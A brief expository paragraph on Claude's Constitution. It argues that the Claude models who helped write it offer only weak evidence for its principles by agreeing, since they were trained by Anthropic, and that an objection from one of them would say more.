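*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and it plays a crucial role in their training. Several Claude models contributed to it, so trained models have had some influence on the principles used to train them. But because Anthropic trained those contributors, their agreement with the document is weak evidence that its principles are right. An objection from one of them would probably be more informative, since their training gives them little reason to object.
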